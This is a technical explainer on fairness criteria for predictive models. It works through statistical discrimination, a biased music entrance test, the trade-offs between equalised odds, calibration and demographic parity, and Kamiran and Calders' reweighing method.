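Aigner and Cain argue that paying people according to the aware prediction is not economic discrimination between groups, because the two groups are equally productive on average and receive the same average pay. Some individuals are overpaid or underpaid because the test is imperfect, but that happens within every group. They compare this to a firm that pays all college graduates their average productivity, which is unfair to the best graduates but not to graduates as a group. An employer that ignored the difference in reliability would also make worse predictions.

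But equally able people can expect different treatment. Aigner and Cain derive that someone of ability Y receives an average prediction of γY when the group average is 0. For someone of ability 2, this is 1.6 in the precise group and 1 in the noisy group. If the company hires everyone with a prediction above 1, the difference is larger, as the chances of being hired below show.

| Ability | Aware, precise group | Aware, noisy group | Blind, precise group | Blind, noisy group |
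|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 13.0% | 28.7% |
| 2 | 93.3% | 50.0% | 80.9% | 66.9% |

With the aware regressor, a very able member of the noisy group has about half the chance of an equally able member of the precise group. Less able members of the noisy group have better chances than their counterparts, but this does not compensate the able ones. Garg and colleagues prove that when a college is selective, applicants above some level of skill always have a better chance if they belong to the precise group, though the gap shrinks towards zero for the most exceptional applicants. Hiding the group narrows the gap at an ability of 2 but creates one in the opposite direction at an ability of 1. To equalise chances at every level of ability, the company would have to give up some of its better information about the precise group.

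The defence based on equal averages is also much weaker for hiring than for pay. If a test is perfect for white applicants and useless for black ones, an employer that hires only people whose expected ability is above average hires half of the white applicants and none of the black ones. Aigner and Cain accept that this outcome is discriminatory, even though the employer has no racial bias and considers only expected ability.

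Aigner and Cain also show that average pay can differ if employers dislike risk. The variance of a worker's ability given the score is 1 − γ, which is 0.2 in the precise group and 0.5 in the noisy group, so a cautious employer would pay the noisy group less. They doubt that this explains much of the real wage gap, which they put at perhaps 10 to 30 per cent between black and white workers with the same schooling. Large firms can spread the risk over many workers, and the least cautious employers would bid up the noisy group's wages. The model also implies that black workers with low scores should earn more than white workers with the same scores unless the discount for risk is very large, and they knew of no data showing this. If unequal precision did cause a large wage gap, they argue, employers would have good reason to pay for tests that work better for the noisy group. Test developers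 had already produced tests for foreign workers in their own languages.

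## A biased entrance test, with gender hidden and with gender visible

With the noisy test, hiding the group left both average predictions at 0 because errors in the two directions cancelled out. The errors do not cancel out if those for one group are mostly in one direction. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of a music course whose initial test fails some talented women but no talented men. Women and men do equally well at the end of the course, but a model that predicts their final results without gender as an input gives women lower predictions on average.

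Half of the women and half of the men have high musical aptitude. The label is 1 for students who pass the final test and 0 for the rest. Students with high aptitude pass it 95 per cent of the time and students with low aptitude 5 per cent of the time, whatever their gender, so half of the women and half of the men pass, and the label is independent of gender. Aptitude is not an input to the model, and the only evidence of it is the result of the initial test. Every man with high aptitude passes the initial test, but 10 per cent of women with high aptitude fail it. Students of either gender with low aptitude have a 5 per cent chance of passing it. The results for 1,000 women and 1,000 men are as follows.

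| Initial test | High aptitude | Low aptitude | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who passed | 500 | 25 | 525 |
| Women who passed | 450 | 25 | 475 |
| Men who failed | 0 | 475 | 475 |
| Women who failed | 50 | 475 | 525 |

### The predictions

With gender hidden, everyone who passed the initial test must receive the same prediction. Of these 1,000 students, 950 have high aptitude, so the chance that a student in this group passes the final test is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Only 50 of the 1,000 who failed have high aptitude, so their chance is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. More men than women passed the initial test, so the average prediction is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women, even though the labels average 0.5 for both.

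The gap comes mostly from the students who failed the initial test. Of these, 50 of the 525 women have high aptitude, and none of the 475 men do. A student's chance of passing the final test is 0.05 plus 0.9 times the share of similar students who have high aptitude. Without gender as an input, the model averages over everyone who failed and predicts 0.095 for each of them. With gender as an input, it can separate the two groups and use a share of 50/525 for the women and zero for the men.

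| Initial test | Gender | Prediction, gender hidden | Prediction, gender visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Men | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Passed | Women | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Failed | Men | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Failed | Women | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average | Men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average | Women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

The table in Ashurst and colleagues' paper has 0.01 instead of 0.05 for men who failed. This looks like a slip, because under their stated probabilities even students with low aptitude have a 5 per cent chance of passing the final test. With 0.01, the men's average would be 0.481, and the two averages would differ.

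Revealing gender closes the gap in averages but reduces the mean squared error by only about 1 per cent, from 0.0860 to 0.0851. A developer who kept only the inputs that clearly improved accuracy might well leave gender out and so create the gap without noticing.

### A fixed penalty and a random one

Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, used an earlier version of the example, in which the initial test gives women lower scores than men of the same aptitude. The final score is Y = γM and the initial score is X = αA + βM, where M is aptitude and A can be 1 for men and −1 for women. Both M and A have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The best linear prediction from the initial score alone is

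γβX / (α² + β²)

which still contains A. If α is 0.5 and β and γ are both 1, the prediction works out at 0.8M + 0.4A, so a woman receives 0.8 less than a man of the same aptitude. With gender as an input, the best linear prediction is (γ/β)(X − αA), which is exactly Y. The model subtracts the penalty, and the predictions become fully independent of gender.

In the pass-or-fail version, the model cannot fully undo the bias. The initial test wrongly fails 50 women in 1,000, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the 475 who failed because of low aptitude, so the model predicts 0.136 for all 525. The average predictions for men and women become equal, but men's predictions still vary more (a variance of 0.18 against 0.15) because the initial test is more informative about men.

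Chiappa and Isaac use their example to criticise "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair as long as it does not explicitly use the sensitive attribute. Hiding gender causes trouble here because the model needs it to interpret the initial music test. The usual objection to unawareness is different: other features can reveal the attribute. The music test reveals very little about gender, since guessing that everyone who passed was a man and everyone who failed was a woman would be right only 52.5 per cent of the time.

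*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a stricter approach, suppression, which also removes features that are highly correlated with the group. Suppression would not help with the music test. The correlation between the initial result and gender is only 0.05, so the test would probably stay in. If the test were removed, every student would receive a prediction of 0.5, which treats the groups equally but does not tell students apart.

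### Introduced total variation

Ashurst and colleagues measure how much a model widens the difference between two groups' averages. They call this introduced total variation, or ITV:

ITV = |E[f | A = 1] − E[f | A = 0]| − |E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]|

In the music example, ITV is 0.04 with gender hidden and 0 with gender visible. ITV is negative when the predictions differ less between the groups than the labels do. Because the formula compares only the sizes of the two differences, ITV would also be 0 for a model that exactly reversed a gap. It would be 0 again for the faulty test for older and younger applicants, where the averages were equal but every high prediction went to one group.

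The training loss also affects how much predictions differ between men and women. In another example from the paper, 80 per cent of male applicants have a maths degree and 20 per cent a statistics degree, and the proportions are reversed for women. On a hiring test, 51 per cent of mathematicians and 49 per cent of statisticians pass, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. A model trained on squared error predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and its average predictions for men and women also differ by 0.012. A model trained to give yes-or-no answers with the fewest mistakes predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. Its average predictions for men and women differ by 0.6, and ITV is 0.588.

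### When a gap can arise

A causal diagram can show whether training could favour such a gap. In the music example the diagram is

gender → initial test ← aptitude → final test

A path in the diagram can carry information between its ends unless a variable on it blocks it. A collider blocks the path unless the collider or something it affects is known. Any other variable on the path blocks it once its value is known. This rule is called d-separation. The initial test is a collider, so the path from gender to the final result is blocked until the model receives the initial result.

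Ashurst and colleagues prove a condition for losses whose best prediction is the conditional expectation. Squared error is one, and cross-entropy, a common loss for training models to predict probabilities, is another. Under such a loss, every optimal predictor can have a positive ITV only if:

- an open path connects the attribute to some feature that the optimal predictor needs;
- the attribute is not an input;
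- an open path still connects the attribute to the label when all the inputs are known.

The music example meets all three requirements when gender is hidden. The degree example fails the third, because the only path from gender to the result runs through the degree, which is an input. Under these losses, giving the model the sensitive attribute always removes the incentive to introduce a gap, because each group's average prediction then equals its average label.

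An auditor can use the condition without access to the model or its data. It may be enough to know that ability affects both test scores and job performance, even if nobody can measure ability directly. But the diagram can only rule out an incentive, and whether a gap arises depends on the probabilities.

To see how often it does, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met the condition. ITV was above 0.01 in 16 per cent of them under a loss of this kind. This suggests that the music example does not depend on unusually convenient numbers, but it is not an estimate of how often real models widen gaps, because real tests are not random draws.

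### When the labels are biased

Giving the model the attribute is a good remedy only if the labels are fair, because the average prediction for each group will match its average label, fair or not. Ashurst and colleagues imagine reviewers who think maths and statistics degrees equally valuable and give both a 5, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. As before, 80 per cent of men studied maths and 80 per cent of women studied statistics. A model trained on these scores with gender as an input would reproduce the full 2-point gap between men and women. With gender hidden, it predicts 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians, and the gap between men and women shrinks to 0.72. Hiding gender helps women on average, but it penalises anyone who studied statistics, including men.

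Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted which of 77,836 American adults would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Black participants were more likely than White ones not to know whether the disease ran in their family (7.2 against 4.4 per cent). They were also less likely to report that it did (5.9 against 8.4 per cent), although the cancer was slightly more common among them. The lack of a reported family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient, much as a failed initial test is weaker evidence of low aptitude in a woman than in a man.

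The model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White ones. Adding race made the predictions better calibrated for both groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the Black share rose from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. The poor records may not explain all of this correction. The cancer rate differed by race (1.5 against 1.3 per cent), so the label was not independent of the attribute, and race may also have been a proxy for other causes of risk, such as worse access to care. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race can perpetuate disparities in other settings, and that it may not improve predictions if the label is biased.

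### Who gains from revealing gender

Even with fair labels, equalizing the average predictions for women and men does little for women with high aptitude, whom the music test treats worst. Their average prediction rises only from 0.824 to 0.826, while that of men with high aptitude rises from 0.905 to 0.907, so the gap stays at about 0.08. For women who pass the initial test, the prediction falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that talented women among them may find this unfair. Predictions rise for women who fail, but most of them have low aptitude. The overall averages become equal because the average prediction rises from 0.136 to 0.174 for women with low aptitude and falls from 0.136 to 0.093 for men with low aptitude.

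Equal average predictions also do not guarantee equal selection rates. Suppose the course admits everyone with a prediction above 0.5. Whether gender is hidden or visible, it then admits everyone who passed the initial test, which is 52.5 per cent of men and 47.5 per cent of women. With gender visible, admitting each student with a probability equal to their prediction would give both groups a rate of 50 per cent, as Ashurst and colleagues point out, but it would raise the share of wrong decisions from 9.5 to 17 per cent. The problem does not arise if the prediction is itself the outcome, such as the amount an insurer pays a customer.

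When places are scarce, revealing gender can make selection far more unequal. Suppose the course has 500 places for the 2,000 applicants and fills them in order of predicted success. With gender visible, every place goes to a man, because 525 men have a prediction of 0.907 and no woman has one above 0.903. With gender hidden, all 1,000 students who passed the initial test are tied, and a lottery among them would give women 47.5 per cent of the places on average.

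The law may also forbid the remedy. *Title VII Civil Rights Act 1964*, published by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces it, bars American employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of sex or race. A model that gives 0.05 to a man who failed the test and 0.136 to a woman who failed it arguably does that. College admissions face similar limits. A Defense Department rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, forbids the institutions it covers from treating applicants differently on the basis of sex. An Education Department rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, does the same.

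Title VII also allows applicants to challenge a test that puts one sex at a disadvantage, even if the employer did not intend it. The employer must then show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, it can still lose by refusing to adopt a suitable alternative. An employer whose test wrongly fails able women therefore has a legal reason to replace it. A better test could also identify the 50 talented women whom the model cannot distinguish from the other women who failed.

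## How the fairness criteria relate when the label is independent of the attribute

When gender was visible, the predictions for the music course were calibrated for both women and men, but talented women still received lower predictions than equally talented men. Researchers know this kind of conflict mainly from two theorems about groups with different base rates (the share of people whose label is 1). The base rates are equal in the music example, so the theorems do not explain the conflict there.

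### When base rates differ

The theorems arose from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Defenders of the program replied that its scores were calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

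Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can rarely satisfy both sides. Besides calibration by group, they required that people with label 1 have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people with label 0. These two "balance" conditions are a version of equalised odds that compares only averages. Write p for a group's base rate, s₁ for the average score among its members with label 1, and s₀ for the average among those with label 0. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p, so

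(1 − p)s₀ + p s₁ = p, or s₀ = (1 − s₁) × p/(1 − p)

If p differs between the groups but s₀ and s₁ do not, the only solution is s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which means perfect prediction. Relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because the base rates must then be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

Chouldechova's theorem concerns yes-or-no ratings. It follows from an identity that holds in every group:

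false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If both groups had the same PPV and false negative rate, the false positive rate would have to be 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

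Calibrated scores can still give equal error rates at a given cut-off, because calibration does not guarantee that groups have equal PPV above that cut-off. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out when this is possible and eliminate the gap in error rates for COMPAS while keeping its scores calibrated. By Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, average scores among people with the same label must still differ between groups.

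### When base rates are equal

If p is the same in both groups, the equation linking s₀ and s₁ is also the same and no longer forces perfect prediction. For example, giving everyone the score p meets all three conditions. But that score is useless, and training for accuracy will not produce it if the features carry any information about the label. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even with equal base rates, the most accurate calibrated scores may violate both balance conditions. When they do, any scores that meet all three conditions are less accurate.

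When the label is independent of the attribute, equalised odds implies both demographic parity and sufficiency. Writing S for the prediction,

P(S, Y | A) = P(S | Y, A) × P(Y | A) = P(S | Y) × P(Y) = P(S, Y)

Equalised odds means that predictions are independent of the attribute given the label. If the label is also independent of the attribute, then the prediction and label are jointly independent of it. Predictions therefore have the same distribution in every group, and so do labels among people with the same prediction.

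Conversely, demographic parity and sufficiency together give P(S, Y | A) = P(Y | S) × P(S), so S and Y are again jointly independent of A, and equalised odds follows. Therefore, when the label is independent of the attribute, equalised odds is equivalent to demographic parity and sufficiency together.

This can be put as an equation about mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another and is zero exactly when they are independent. Since I(Y; A) = 0,

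I(S; A | Y) = I(S; A) + I(Y; A | S)

The left-hand side measures the violation of equalised odds. The right-hand side is the violation of demographic parity plus the violation of sufficiency.

Neither sufficiency nor demographic parity alone guarantees equalised odds. The faulty test for older and younger applicants showed this for sufficiency. For demographic parity, suppose ability Y is distributed symmetrically around 0, and a predictor returns Y in one group and −Y in the other. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, but a person of ability 2 is predicted to have ability 2 in one group and −2 in the other.

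Although nobody would train a predictor to return −Y, less extreme cases occur, such as the company that selects carefully from one group and carelessly from another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that this can happen naturally when there is little training data on one group. Their other objection to demographic parity, that it can rule out a perfect predictor, does not apply when the label is independent of the attribute.

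For yes-or-no labels and predictions between 0 and 1, Ashurst and colleagues prove a weaker result that also covers unequal base rates. Under equalised odds, the gap between two groups' average predictions is never larger than the gap between their average labels.

### Yes-or-no labels

For a yes-or-no label that is independent of the attribute, the optimal attribute-aware regressor satisfies demographic parity exactly when it satisfies equalised odds. It is always calibrated by group, and the average of a yes-or-no label determines its whole distribution, so sufficiency holds automatically. Only demographic parity is then missing. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

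P(f = s | Y = 1, A = a) = s × P(f = s | A = a) / p

If the share of members who receive the prediction s is equal across groups, then the share among members with label 1 is also equal across groups. The same holds for label 0, with the factor (1 − s)/(1 − p) in place of s/p.

The average prediction among people with label 1 depends on the group only through the variance of its predictions:

E[f | Y = 1, A] = E[fY | A]/p = E[f² | A]/p = p + Var(f | A)/p

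The second step replaces Y with its average given the inputs, which is f. The third step uses the fact that predictions average p in each group. Among people with label 0, the average prediction is p − Var(f | A)/(1 − p). Two groups therefore have the same average prediction among people with the same label exactly when their predictions have the same variance.

In the music example with gender visible, p is 0.5 and men's predictions vary more.

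| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of predictions | 0.183 | 0.147 |
| Average prediction for students who pass the final test | 0.866 | 0.793 |
| Average prediction for students who fail it | 0.134 | 0.207 |

The gap among students who pass the final test is almost the same when gender is hidden (0.867 against 0.790). So revealing gender equalises the overall averages but brings the predictions very little closer to equalised odds.

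The predictions are worse for women in both rows, too low for those who pass and too high for those who fail. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues explain this geometrically in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). They plot the average prediction among people with label 0 against how far the average prediction falls below 1 among people with label 1. All calibrated predictions for a group lie on a line whose slope depends only on the base rate. Groups with equal base rates share a line, and the group with less informative features is further from the origin, so both of its errors are larger.

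Equal variances make the averages equal but do not guarantee equalised odds. In the earlier example where one group's predictions are 0.3 or 0.7 and the other's are 0, 0.5 or 1, both variances are 0.04, so the average prediction for able people is 0.58 in each group. But 70 per cent of able people in the first group have a prediction above 0.6, compared with 16 per cent in the second.

### Real-valued labels

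The equivalence does not hold for real-valued labels, because calibration fixes only the average label among people with the same prediction. Suppose ability is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 in each of two groups. An application form sorts the people in each group into two equally large classes, as follows.

| Optimal prediction | Abilities in group 0 | Abilities in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
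| 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 6 |

Half of each group receives 4 and half receives 3, so demographic parity holds. Equalised odds fails because a person of ability 6 receives 4 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. Sufficiency also fails because, among people who receive 4, abilities range from 2 to 6 in group 0 but only from 3 to 5 in group 1.

When the label is independent of the attribute, equalised odds implies demographic parity, so it still requires the predictions to have equal variances across groups. For the optimal aware regressor, the best-fitting straight line of predictions against labels has slope Var(f | A)/Var(Y). With the noisy test, this slope is the test's reliability, which differs between the groups.

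Real-valued labels also make equalised odds harder to check, because the data may contain no two people with exactly the same label. *FairReweighing* (2025) addresses this by estimating probability densities, using data from people with similar labels.

### The price of equalised odds

If the label Y is independent of the attribute A, a prediction S that satisfies equalised odds has the same mean squared error in every group. This is because S and Y are then jointly independent of A, so E[(Y − S)² | A] cannot depend on A. The error in each group is at least the lowest error attainable from the features there, so the common error must be at least the lowest attainable in the group that is hardest to predict. This holds for any such predictor, including one that uses random numbers.

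| Example | Lowest error in each group | Lowest overall error | Lowest error under equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy test | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Test that works for one group only | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Music test | 0.067 and 0.103 | 0.085 | 0.103 |

In the noisy-test example, a company can reach the bound by adding random noise with a variance of 0.75 to the precise group's scores, so that every score has a noise variance of 1, and then halving each score to get the prediction. If the test works for only one group, predictions for the other group cannot vary with ability. Under equalised odds, predictions for the first group cannot vary with ability either, so the best prediction is 0 for everyone.

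In the music example, the school can make the initial test as uninformative for men as it is for women by randomly failing 10 per cent of the men who passed and passing about 0.5 per cent of the men who failed. Everyone recorded as passing would then receive a prediction of 0.903, and everyone recorded as failing would receive 0.136. Women already received these predictions, so no woman's prediction improves. But women would gain in a competition for 500 places. Every place goes to a man without the change, whereas afterwards 475 men and 475 women on average would tie for the top prediction, and a lottery among them would give women about half the places.

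Pleiss and colleagues study a related method, which ignores information about randomly chosen members of the better-predicted group and predicts the group's average for them. In the music test, it would give about 20 per cent of men a prediction of 0.5. Predictions would stay calibrated and the averages in the table above would become equal, but full equalised odds would still fail because only men would receive 0.5. Pleiss and colleagues call the method unsatisfying because most practitioners would object to randomising predictions in health care or criminal justice.

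The bound is not always attainable. In the example with abilities from 1 to 6, the lowest error is 2.67 in both groups, so the bound suggests that equalised odds might not increase the error. But the form in group 0 shows only whether ability is odd or even, so any predictor must treat all odd abilities alike and all even abilities alike. In group 1, it must treat 3, 4 and 5 alike. Under equalised odds, both constraints apply in both groups. Since 3 is odd and 4 is even, treating them alike means treating every ability alike. The best prediction is then 3.5 for everyone, with an error of 2.92.

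It can be hard even to find out whether a useful fair score exists. Kleinberg and colleagues consider rules that give the same score to everyone with the same features. They prove that, for yes-or-no labels with equal base rates, it is NP-complete to decide whether any such rule can meet their three conditions without giving everyone the same score. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

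### Randomness and partial fairness

The random noise in the hiring example is hard to avoid. A predictor that multiplies each group's scores by a fixed number gives equally able people the same average prediction only if the multiplier k is the same in both groups. The variance of the predictions among equally able people is then 0.25k² in the precise group and k² in the noisy group, so equalised odds fails unless k is 0.

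Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, study this problem for regression in general. They consider linear models in which the features and the label each contain random variation unrelated to the attribute. In these models, no linear predictor that uses the features satisfies equalised odds unless both sources of variation are normally distributed. For deterministic predictors of any form, they derive a necessary and sufficient condition for equalised odds, but the condition rarely holds. If predictors can use random numbers, then under mild assumptions there is one that satisfies equalised odds and still depends on the inputs.

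These theorems all assume that the label depends on the attribute, so they do not directly cover an independent label. Even where the last theorem applies, a prediction can depend on the inputs without being accurate. When the test works for only one group, using random numbers does not help, because every predictor that satisfies equalised odds is unrelated to ability.

A company might accept a small violation of equalised odds instead. Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studies how much information about the label predictions can carry at each level of violation, measuring both with mutual information. If the company can choose at random between two models and disclose which one it used, each further reduction of the same size in the violation loses at least as much information as the last. On a dataset of 45,000 bank records, Xu found that the loss rose steeply close to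 exact equalised odds, while allowing a very small violation preserved nearly all the information.

Xu also proves that, under certain conditions, any prediction more informative than the best one without the attribute must violate equalised odds. One condition is that the features be independent of the attribute among people with the same label. If the label is also independent of the attribute, then the features and label are jointly independent of it. The attribute then adds nothing to the prediction, and equalised odds can be satisfied without losing accuracy. Equalised odds does reduce accuracy in the hiring and music examples because scores are distributed differently in each group among equally able people, which violates the condition.

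Mutual information can also be a misleading measure of unfairness, because it ignores how large the differences between predictions are. With gender visible, each of the four predictions in the music example goes to only one gender, so the violation of equalised odds is 1 bit, the maximum, even though the predictions 0.907 and 0.903 are nearly the same. With gender hidden, the violation is about 0.01 bits, although the gap in average predictions among students who pass the final test is slightly larger than with gender visible.

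Another compromise is to keep sufficiency and come as close to equalised odds as possible. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives an algorithm that does this for yes-or-no decisions. In its experiments, the decisions were often about as accurate as the most accurate ones that satisfy sufficiency.

### The case for each criterion

Supporters of demographic parity often argue that groups are equally able and only look different because of how they are measured. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) separate two versions of this view. Groups may have equal abilities now, or they may have had equal potential at birth but developed it to different degrees because of circumstances such as schooling and family income. An independent label corresponds to equal abilities now, the version that most directly supports demographic parity. But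 Hertweck and colleagues use two counterexamples to argue that knowing that differences in features come from injustice or measurement error is not enough to decide whether to impose demographic parity.

The argument for equalised odds is that people should not be worse off because a decision-maker has poor information about their group. Hardt and colleagues say the criterion makes the decision-maker bear this burden instead, which gives it a reason to collect better data. In the noisy test example, making the test equally precise for both groups would cut the company's error to 0.2. That is a reduction of 0.3 under equalised odds, but only 0.15 for a company free to use the most accurate predictions.

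Supporters of calibration and sufficiency want a score to mean the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and colleagues note that otherwise a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Chouldechova adds that calibration is a widely accepted fairness standard in educational and psychological testing. If the company adds noise to the group whose scores are more precise and then recalculates its predictions, they stay calibrated, but this discards information that could have helped able members of that group.

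*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) criticises comparisons of error rates. Even if a company applies the same cut-off to everyone, error rates will differ when the groups have different distributions of risk, so a gap does not prove discrimination. In the music example, a cut-off of 0.5 admits 95 per cent of the men who would pass the final test but only 86 per cent of the women. The criticism partly applies here, because the school uses one cut-off for everyone. But such gaps often have an innocent explanation in different base rates, which an independent label rules out. The gap here arises because the test identifies talented men better than talented women, which the school may be able to fix.

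Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, propose choosing a criterion by asking how the data came about. Their aim is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. They match it to a different criterion in each of three settings:

| How the data came about | Example | Matching criterion |
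|---|---|---|
| The attribute affects how people record the label | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
| The label and the attribute affect who enters the data | Sick people and richer people are more likely to have laboratory tests | Equalised odds |
| The features and the attribute affect who enters the data | A bank has records only of people who chose to become customers | Calibration |

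They tested this on American income data with an invented attribute, creating one biased dataset for each setting. In each dataset, their counterfactually fair predictor met the criterion for that setting to within 0.005. It sometimes missed the other criteria by much more, with a calibration gap of 0.82 when the label contained errors.

This guidance does not apply to the noisy test or the music test. Anthis and Veitch assume that, once the attribute is known, features affected by it carry no extra information about the label. Both examples break this assumption, because the group affects the test result and the result still gives information about ability within each group. The examples also have errors in a feature, whereas Anthis and Veitch's first setting has errors in the label.

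## Reweighting records until the label is independent of the attribute

In past records the label often depends on the attribute, for example because a company hired men more readily than women. A developer can make the two independent in the training data by giving some records more weight than others, which is one form of joint balancing. Kamiran and Calders (2011) proposed the best-known version, reweighing, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*.

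### The weights

A record with attribute a and label y receives the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its combination of label and attribute if the two were independent, divided by the share that actually have it. Training multiplies each record's error by its weight, so records count for more when their combination is rarer than it would be under independence.

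Kamiran and Calders give an example with five men and five women who applied for jobs. The company hired four of the men and two of the women. Half of the applicants were women and 60 per cent of all applicants got a job, so if hiring were independent of sex, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of the records. They actually make up 20 per cent, so each hired woman's record receives a weight of 30/20 = 1.5.

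| Group | Outcome | Records | Share under independence | Actual share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | hired | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men | rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Women | hired | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women | rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |

In the weighted data, three out of five applicants in each group got a job, so the label is independent of gender. This always works, because multiplying P(a, y) by the weight gives P(a)P(y). The sizes of the groups and the overall share of people hired stay the same, and no label changes. If a learning algorithm cannot use weights, the developer can duplicate and drop records to get the same proportions.

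Kamiran and Calders reasoned that a model trained on data without discrimination is likely to discriminate less in its predictions. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) states the underlying assumption that predictions approximate the labels, so if the labels are independent of the attribute, the predictions probably are too. The faulty test for older and younger applicants is a counterexample. Reweighting would not help there because the label is already independent of the attribute, so every weight is 1. The same is true of the noisy test and the music test.

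### What the weights leave alone

The weight depends only on group and label, so all hired women have the same weight, and the distribution of features among them stays as it was. The same is true of the other three combinations. Multiplying the original distribution P(x | y, a) P(a, y) by the weight gives

P_w(x, a, y) = P(x | y, a) P(a) P(y)

Dividing by P(a) and adding up over the labels gives the weighted distribution of features within a group:

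P_w(x | a) = Σ_y P(x | y, a) P(y)

In the weighted data, the distribution of features can differ between groups only through P(x | y, a). If people with the same label have the same distribution of features in every group, so that P(X | Y, A) = P(X | Y), then the features are independent of the attribute in the weighted data, and any model that does not take the attribute as input satisfies demographic parity on that data. Whether this condition holds depends on how the features, label and attribute came to be related.

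It fails for the ten applicants. Three of the four hired men applied for board-level jobs, compared with one of the two hired women. All three rejected women applied for jobs in education, and the rejected man applied for one in healthcare. After reweighting, a blind regressor that uses only the type of job predicts 1 for board-level jobs, 0 for education and 0.53 for healthcare. Its average prediction in the weighted data is 0.74 for men and 0.46 for women, although the label averages 0.6 for both.

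The guarantee also covers only the weighted data, but the people a model assesses in use are unweighted, so Kamiran and Calders tested their models on unaltered records. In the real population, the features in group a follow Σ_y P(x | y, a) P(y | a), and the last factor still depends on the group. So even if the condition holds, a blind model satisfies equalised odds in the real population but generally not demographic parity. The average predictions for the original ten applicants show how little reweighting can change.

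| Regressor | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, without weights | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Blind, reweighted | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Aware, without weights | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Aware, reweighted | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Larger datasets also show gaps that reweighting narrows but does not close. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, trained three kinds of model to predict which Americans have a high income. Without weights, the models predicted a high income for women about a third as often as for men. Reweighting raised this ratio to between 0.56 and 0.63, still short of the 1 that demographic parity requires. But it overcorrected for equalised odds. Among people who really had a high income, women went from being slightly less likely than men to receive the correct prediction to being 1.25 to 1.31 times as likely.

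Kamiran and Calders also proposed preferential sampling, which duplicates and drops the records closest to the border between acceptance and rejection. On similar census data, it reduced the gap between groups in a decision tree's rate of positive predictions from 16.5 to 3.3 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.1 to 84.3 per cent. In Cavus and Yardimci's experiments, it brought the ratio of positive prediction rates close to 1, but high-earning women became at least 1.6 times as likely as high-earning men to be identified as high earners.

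In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) compared the original weights with equal weights on eleven datasets, using random forests (models that average many decision trees). The original weights did not give a significantly better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than equal weights. Weights found by repeated trial and selection did better, especially for demographic parity, but the search required training many models.

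### Who bears the cost

Reweighting raises predictions for one group and lowers them for the other. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured both effects in simulations of a yes-or-no event such as an illness. Group A made up either a fifth or half of the population. The event affected 7, 10 or 13.5 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B. For each of the six combinations, they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people and trained six types of classifier with and without weights. The labels were accurate, and the classifiers were given each person's group as an input.

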